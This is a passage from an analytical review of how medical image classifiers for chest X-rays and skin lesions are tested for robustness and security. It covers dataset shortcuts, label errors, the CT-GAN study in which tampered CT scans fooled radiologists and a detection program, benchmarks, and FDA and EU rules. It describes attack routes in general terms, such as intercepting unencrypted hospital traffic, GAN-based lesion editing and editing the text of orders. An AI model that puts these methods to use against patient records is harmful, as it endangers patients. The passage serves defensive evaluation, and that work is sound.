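A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one collection but is not part of the disease. Oakden-Rayner found an example in ChestX-ray14, where 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. In many of these X-rays he saw no other sign of pneumothorax, probably because the drain had worked. A program that reported pneumothorax whenever it detected a drain would catch that 80% but miss all the untreated patients, for whom a warning matters most.

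An invented score shows what this means for an attack. Let $c$ be 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 if not, and let $d$ be 1 if there is a drain. The classifier reports pneumothorax when

$$s = c + 2d - 1.5$$

is above zero. A patient with a collapsed lung and a drain scores 1.5. If the attacker paints out the drain, the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier answers "healthy", although the collapsed lung is still plainly visible. A patient who has not yet received a drain also scores −0.5, so the classifier misses the disease without any attack.

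Shortcuts can distort a robustness score in either direction. A drain or a ruler differs from its surroundings by many brightness levels, so a perturbation of one or two levels can't erase it. A network that relies on it might therefore pass a test with a small perturbation budget but fail when someone edits out the object. Faint shortcuts, such as traces of a hospital's image processing, are easier to change within a small budget and would make the network look fragile.

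Hiding the lesion is a direct way to look for shortcuts in skin images. In 2019, Bissoto and co-authors blacked out the lesion in dermoscopic images and found that networks could still classify them better than chance. The networks must have been using the rest of the image. This can be legitimate, because the skin around a mole can carry medical information, such as sun damage, but ink, rulers and the dark border that some dermatoscopes leave carry no such information.

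Cassidy's team looked for such features with heat maps, several of which highlighted ink, measuring scales or fluid instead of the lesion. The maps do not show that ink or rulers helped the networks get the right answer. Many of them come from the 2017 test images, on which the networks could barely distinguish melanoma from anything else (AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.56). The team also labelled the artefacts in their balanced set and found that dark borders were much less common in images of melanoma. Networks trained on this set could use a missing border as a sign of cancer.

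### Recognising the collection instead of the disease

Images from the same collection can share a recognisable look. Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, using only the pixels. It was right for practically every image from ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest and about 90% of those from CheXpert, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scanners, image processing and printed text are more likely causes than the small differences in patients and diseases, which are hardly enough to explain this accuracy.

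Shortcuts matter most when a tester builds a set from several sources. If all the pneumonia images come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a network can reach nearly perfect accuracy by recognising the hospital. An attacker can then fool the network just by disguising where an image came from.

Performance also drops when the test images come from another hospital. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on all four collections, with six labels. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the networks.

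| Test images | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.914 |
| PadChest | 0.723 | 0.882 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| CheXpert | 0.516 | 0.538 |

With thresholds set on ChestX-ray14, the ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, meaning it gave almost every image almost every label. An attacker would almost never need to alter an image to cause a false alarm. A model's accuracy under attack can't exceed its accuracy without one, so high robust accuracy on ChestX-ray14 doesn't guarantee the same at a hospital where the model already fails on unaltered images.

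Part of the drop may be an artefact of this experiment. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored close to chance on CheXpert, even though the same software labelled both collections. Yet two of those networks reached 0.84 and 0.86 on PadChest, which comes from a hospital in another country. A mismatch in how the images were scaled or processed could produce this pattern. Rafferty and Rajan also used only one random seed.

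### Age, sex and skin colour

The DenseNet-161's performance on ChestX-ray14 differed by patient age and sex. Its AUROC was 0.938 for patients aged 40 to 64, 0.851 for younger patients and 0.612 for older ones. It was 0.933 for men and 0.901 for women. Among the older patients, the average specificity was only 0.103, so the network reported about nine out of ten absent findings as present.

Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to the small number of older patients, who make up 11.9% of the images they used. Their results for PadChest don't fit that explanation well. Patients over 65 make up 62.6% of its images, yet the AUROC was 0.824 for them and 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64. Women also had the lower AUROC in PadChest, although they were a slight majority. Older patients may be harder to diagnose because they more often have several diseases at once.

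The figure of 0.612 is also unstable. The test set had about 3,100 images, of which perhaps 370 showed older patients. If pneumonia was as common in those images as in the whole set, only about seven of them showed it.

An overall robustness score can hide differences like these. If a classifier withstands an attack on 80% of images from patients aged 65 or under but only 30% of images from older patients, its overall robust accuracy on this set is 74%. The NIH publishes each patient's age and sex, so testers can report results for each group with little extra work.

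Testers usually can't compare a classifier's results across skin colours. Rotemberg and colleagues list age, sex and body part among the details supplied with each image in the 2020 ISIC set, but not skin colour. One contributing hospital, in Vienna, drew its images from a programme whose patients are mostly fair-skinned people of European descent. Melanoma in people with dark skin often appears on the palms or soles. The training set has 375 images from these sites, and only five show melanoma, which is too few to estimate how well a classifier withstands attacks on such lesions.

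### Repairing a test set

The most useful fix for label errors in chest X-rays is to score the attack on images that radiologists have labelled by eye. Google Cloud offers two sets of such labels for part of ChestX-ray14, and the RSNA built its pneumonia set from the same collection with radiologists' labels. These sets are small. With 810 images, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points either way, but for most purposes that is a smaller problem than having a quarter of the labels wrong. The tester should separately count the answers that the attack changed from clinically right to wrong.

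For skin lesions, researchers have already published several cleaned sets:

- ISIC (2020) offers a list of the 425 duplicates for download next to the 2020 images.
- Cassidy's team published the file lists for their cleaned training set.
- *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found duplicates, wrong labels and overlap between training and test images, and provides corrected versions.
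- *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* gives revised lists for six test sets, from which its team removed irrelevant images and near duplicates after several dermatologists had confirmed them. It estimates the share of wrong labels.

File names and checksums miss some duplicate images. Dzieniszewska, Garbat and colleagues (2025) assembled a new test set of 1,104 melanoma images for *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset*, and removed 146 that had the same ISIC number as an image in the challenge sets. Software that compares the pictures themselves then found 33 more under different numbers. Researchers can use such software before dividing images into training and test sets, and then keep all images from one patient, or at least from one lesion, in the same set.

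Excluding a list of files cannot remove a shortcut, because the shortcut may be present in thousands of legitimate images. Testing on a different collection can expose it, but a poor result there may have other causes. Dzieniszewska and colleagues found that the best ISIC-trained models recognised only about 55% of the melanomas in their new set, although the models' developers had reported accuracies of 91% to 98% on ISIC images. Those accuracies were measured on many benign lesions as well, while the new set contains only melanomas, most of them early and hard to recognise. To find out whether a shortcut is responsible, a tester has to remove the suspected feature without changing the lesion and see whether the diagnosis changes.

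## What a security testbed needs and these collections lack

Better labels and cleaner splits improve the test of a classifier, but in a hospital the classifier is only one of several systems that handle an image, and an attacker can target any of them. A test that starts with a PNG file and ends with a probability covers a small part of the image's path through those systems.

### From scanner to report

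Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, describe how images usually travel through a hospital. A technician takes the image at the scanner's control workstation, which sends it as a DICOM file to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the central archive from which radiologists open images. Another server, the radiology information system (RIS), holds the doctors' orders and the radiologists' reports. A classifier would typically fetch the image from the archive, shrink and rescale it, compute probabilities, compare them with fixed thresholds and pass the result to the radiologist.

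| Point on the route | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|
| Before capture | Draw on the skin or put a sticker on the lens |
| Scanner workstation and its connection to the archive | Alter images before anyone has seen them |
| Archive | Alter or swap stored images, including older ones kept for comparison |
| RIS | Change the order, the patient's details or the finished report |
| Classifier's computer | Change the preprocessing, the thresholds or the model's weights |
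| Radiologist's workstation | Alter what one radiologist sees |

Nearly all digital attacks on ChestX-ray14 and ISIC images alter the classifier's input after preprocessing. Few real attackers would have access only at that point. Someone who can rewrite the report in the radiology information system (RIS) doesn't need adversarial noise, and a dishonest doctor who controls only the camera can't use projected gradient descent (PGD) on the finished file.

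Skin-lesion images take a shorter route to the classifier. A phone app uses the phone's own camera and often runs the classifier on the same phone, so there may be no hospital network to break into, but the person holding the phone controls the picture.

### Tampering with CT scans

Mirsky's team tested part of the route in a working radiology department, with the hospital's permission. They took 30 seconds to connect a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive's network, then scanned a medical dummy. The workstation sent one copy of the scan unencrypted to a web viewer. It sent another to the archive over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but the team could still read it. Within ten minutes they also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The archive's supplier, which has over 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its hospitals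 do not encrypt this traffic.

The team altered scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Their software cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks its centre and uses the GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version adds large lung nodules, which suggest cancer, and another removes them.

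Three radiologists and a cancer-detection program read 80 scans from a public collection. Of these, 30 had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed and 20 were unaltered. The radiologists did not know about the tampering.

| Reader | Cancer added, read as cancer | Cancer removed, read as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
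| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Detection program | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Mirsky and colleagues' own figures show that the program still found cancer in four patients whose cancer they had tried to remove, although they write that it misdiagnosed every altered scan. In a second trial with 20 scans, the radiologists knew that some were fake. They were 61% accurate at detecting added cancers and 39% accurate at detecting removals, and they also called some real findings fake.

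Simple cut-and-paste did much worse. When the software pasted nodules from other patients into ten scans, one radiologist recognised all ten as fake, but also mistook three of the ten genuine ones for fakes. The pasted nodules did not fit the surrounding anatomy and had the wrong noise pattern.

As with edited X-rays, the detection program is right if it reports no tumour in a scan that no longer shows one. Calling the edit an attack on the program is therefore misleading, and adversarial training would not help. The hospital has to detect that someone changed the file.

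Mirsky's team recommend encrypting the traffic and having the scanner add a digital signature to each scan. A signature is harder to forge than the hash that Finlayson's team proposed, because an attacker who can replace both a file and its stored hash can compute a new hash, but can't produce a valid signature without the scanner's secret key. The DICOM standard already supports signatures and some suppliers offer them, but Mirsky's team had not seen a hospital archive that used them. A signature also protects a scan only if the radiologist's viewer checks it.

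The experiment did not follow an altered scan from the scanner to a diagnosis. The hospital test used a dummy, while the radiologists read scans from a public collection. The team writes in the abstract that they manipulated scans on the network, but in their account of the hospital test they describe only intercepting them. The encryption findings date from 2019, and hospitals may have improved since.

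### What the two collections supply

| A test of the route needs | ChestX-ray14 | ISIC Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Original files with full bit depth and metadata | No, reduced PNG copies and a short table | Partly, mostly JPEG photographs with a separate table |
| Earlier images of the same patient | Yes, for many patients | Partly, with patient or lesion numbers in some sets |
| The product, with its preprocessing and thresholds | No | No |
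| A fixed threat model | No | No |
| A shared set of attacked images | No | No |
| A hidden test set | No, the test labels are public | Partly, ISIC withholds some diagnoses |
| A record of clinical harm | No | No |

An ordinary PNG has 256 grey levels, while hospital X-rays often have 4,096, so one PNG level covers 16 original levels. This affects which attacks an attacker could deliver. Ma's changes of 0.3 of a PNG level would mostly disappear when saved in an ordinary PNG, but in a file with 4,096 levels they amount to about five levels and would survive.

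Even an ordinary image file might hold the attack if the attacker changes the full-size image. When software shrinks an X-ray from 2,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, each new pixel covers about 120 original ones. If the software averages them, an attacker who makes 36 of the 120 brighter by one level raises the average by 0.3 of a level. If the software samples only a few of them, most of the change may disappear. A tester who attacks the small image directly can't tell which would happen in a real product.

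A DICOM file also has a header, which identifies the patient and can contain settings for converting stored values into brightness on the screen. An attacker could change these settings without altering the stored values. Testers can't try this on the NIH's PNG files, so MIMIC-CXR, which is distributed as DICOM files, is a better starting point.

**Earlier images.** ChestX-ray14 is the most useful collection for testing checks against a patient's earlier images, because it has repeated X-rays of thousands of patients. A tester could use an image generator to add a disease to one X-ray, then see whether the comparison that Finlayson's team proposed for insurers still matches that X-ray to the patient. This is harder with ISIC images because several photographs of a mole may come from the same visit.

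A security testbed needs the finished product, which a collection of images can't supply. The product's decision threshold can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack lowers the predicted probability of melanoma from 90% to 30%. A researcher using a 50% threshold would count that as a success, but a product with a 20% threshold would still flag the lesion. Tests of Moleanalyzer Pro and three phone apps show that researchers can test finished products on skin images.

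**Threat model.** Researchers have no agreed limit on perturbation size, so their budgets have ranged from 0.2 brightness levels in Ma's tests to apparently about 76 in Rao's. A threat model for the whole route would also have to state where the attacker acts, what he can see and which wrong diagnosis he wants.

A security testbed needs a shared set of attacked images, which these collections lack. Mirsky's team published their altered CT scans, and the NIH's terms would allow the same for ChestX-ray14. Researchers could then compare detectors on identical images. The set would be less useful for comparing classifiers, because an image made to fool one network may not fool another. Developers could also train on the published attacks and do well on them without resisting new ones.

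**Hidden tests.** Withheld diagnoses, like those for ISIC's 2019 and 2020 test images, hinder attack tests by outsiders. A security test would work better if developers submitted their models and the organiser ran the attacks on images that nobody else has. Developers may be reluctant to hand over their weights, but the organiser could still run black-box attacks without them.

**Harm.** Neither collection shows what a wrong answer would have led to. The biopsy results for ISIC melanomas at least let a tester count missed cancers separately from false alarms. Mirsky's team also asked the radiologists what should happen next. They agreed that a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. A similar study could show doctors a classifier's attacked output and record whether their decisions change, since a doctor who looks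 at the image may overrule the classifier.

### Benchmarks built for robustness

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) supplies corrupted copies of twelve medical test sets, including ChestMNIST and DermaMNIST, at 224 by 224 pixels. Each corruption comes in five strengths. Those two sets both get noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The skin images also get black corners and printed characters, which dermatoscopes and cameras can leave on real photographs.

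The team measure balanced error, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. For each network and type of corruption, they add up the network's errors at the five strengths, $e_1$ to $e_5$, and divide by the sum of the errors $a_1$ to $a_5$ that AlexNet, an older network, makes on the same images:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 + e_5}{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5}$$

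Averaged over all twelve sets, a ResNet-50 made 31.5% more errors than AlexNet by this measure, while a vision transformer made 23.7% fewer. The ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones, and the transformer's fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. This benchmark has no attacker, so a network that does well on it could still fail completely under PGD.

One result from Di Salvo and colleagues is a useful warning for anyone who publishes a fixed set of attacked images. They trained a ResNet-18 on images with their own corruptions and tested it both after training on every type of corruption and after training without the tested category, such as blur.

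| AUROC on corrupted images | ChestMNIST | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.662 | 0.781 |
| Trained on other categories of corruption | 0.709 | 0.849 |
| Trained on all categories, including the tested one | 0.763 | 0.944 |

The network lost more than half of the improvement when tested on an unfamiliar category. For the same reason, a defence trained on a public set of attacks could easily look better than it is.

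*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark for vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. It has 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, covering seven kinds of imaging, 20 regions of the body and 34 questions. A question might be how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on. The images are "adversarial" only in the sense that they are easy for people but hard for models, since nobody altered them to cause a mistake.

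| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |

Mayer's team report that the accuracy of the three best models dropped by 39% to 51% in relative terms, or 26 to 41 percentage points. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. Larger models did no better on rare anatomy. In one family, the smallest version scored 25.0% and the largest 25.9%. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of them.

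Accuracy on typical images may overstate how well the models read images. A program that ignored every picture and gave the textbook answer would get nearly all the typical images right and all the rare ones wrong, scoring about 50% overall, which is also roughly what the 25 models averaged. The leading models in the test are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Mayer and colleagues also found that models given a false hint of unusual anatomy made mistakes on typical images. This suggests that if a hospital gave such a model the doctor's order along with the image, someone with access to the radiology information system might change the diagnosis by editing only the text of the order. A signature on the image would not reveal the edit. The team did not test such an attack, and most of the classifiers in this literature don't read text.

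Two other projects don't test image classifiers, despite their promising names. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (Wang, Zhang and Yagemann, 2025) proposes testing whether language models give dangerous medical advice or leak patients' details. The tests would use invented patient records and two small, old language models, so that anyone could run them on an ordinary computer. The paper presents no results and leaves radiology for later.

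*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents can carry out a security audit from written instructions. Each agent received a trained prediction model and a table of patient data, either measurements of breast tumours or intensive-care records. It had to write the code for FGSM and two other attacks, check how well the model's probabilities matched real outcomes, and combine the results into one score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 18 runs cost $8 with GPT-4.1 and $12 with Claude.

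The agents' success shows that they can follow a detailed protocol, but it doesn't validate the protocol. Eniolade notes that the score comes from a companion paper that has not been independently peer reviewed. An image version of the protocol would also need stronger attacks than FGSM. If someone wrote a good one, though, agents might make it affordable to run at hospitals without security experts.

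### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, treats a device as part of a system that includes the hospital's network, so it covers much more of the route than the academic tests do. It recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model and evidence that their protections work. They should test how the device handles malformed and unexpected inputs, look for passwords written into the code, and have testers try to break in. The reports should state how independent the testers were, what they tested, for how long and by which methods. After release, manufacturers should repeat the testing regularly, for example every year.

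The guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of what it defines as "cyber devices" to have a plan for dealing with newly discovered vulnerabilities and to supply a list of the software components. The guidance's sections on testing and labelling mention no image collection, no attack on a machine-learning model and no pass mark. A penetration test of the kind they describe could well have found the unencrypted traffic in Mirsky's hospital, but it would not necessarily include PGD.

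In a separate January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address data poisoning, model evasion, and model theft, among other risks, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Evasion covers adversarial examples, and poisoning covers backdoors. These are categories of threat, so a manufacturer still has to choose the attack, the budget and the images. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its publication plan. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, stressed in October 2026 that the draft's proposals are not current requirements.

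The FDA already seems to be asking about these threats. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in security questions specific to machine learning, including some about data poisoning. Some questions concerned products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm gives no counts and has a commercial interest in the subject, but it sees the FDA's questions to its clients, which the public usually doesn't.

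Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many AI-based medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples and data poisoning, but it doesn't set the required level or prescribe a dataset. Its requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.

Gerhart and Iyangar want regulators to require adversarial testing, with standard benchmarks and certification. Such a mandate could do little good without a defined test. A manufacturer might run FGSM on small PNG images, report high robust accuracy and appear to have dealt with evasion. The FDA's request for details of the testers' methods would at least let a reviewer notice how weak the attack was. To get comparable results, a regulator would also have to specify the attacker's access and require attacks adapted to the product's defences,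 run on the finished product with original image files.
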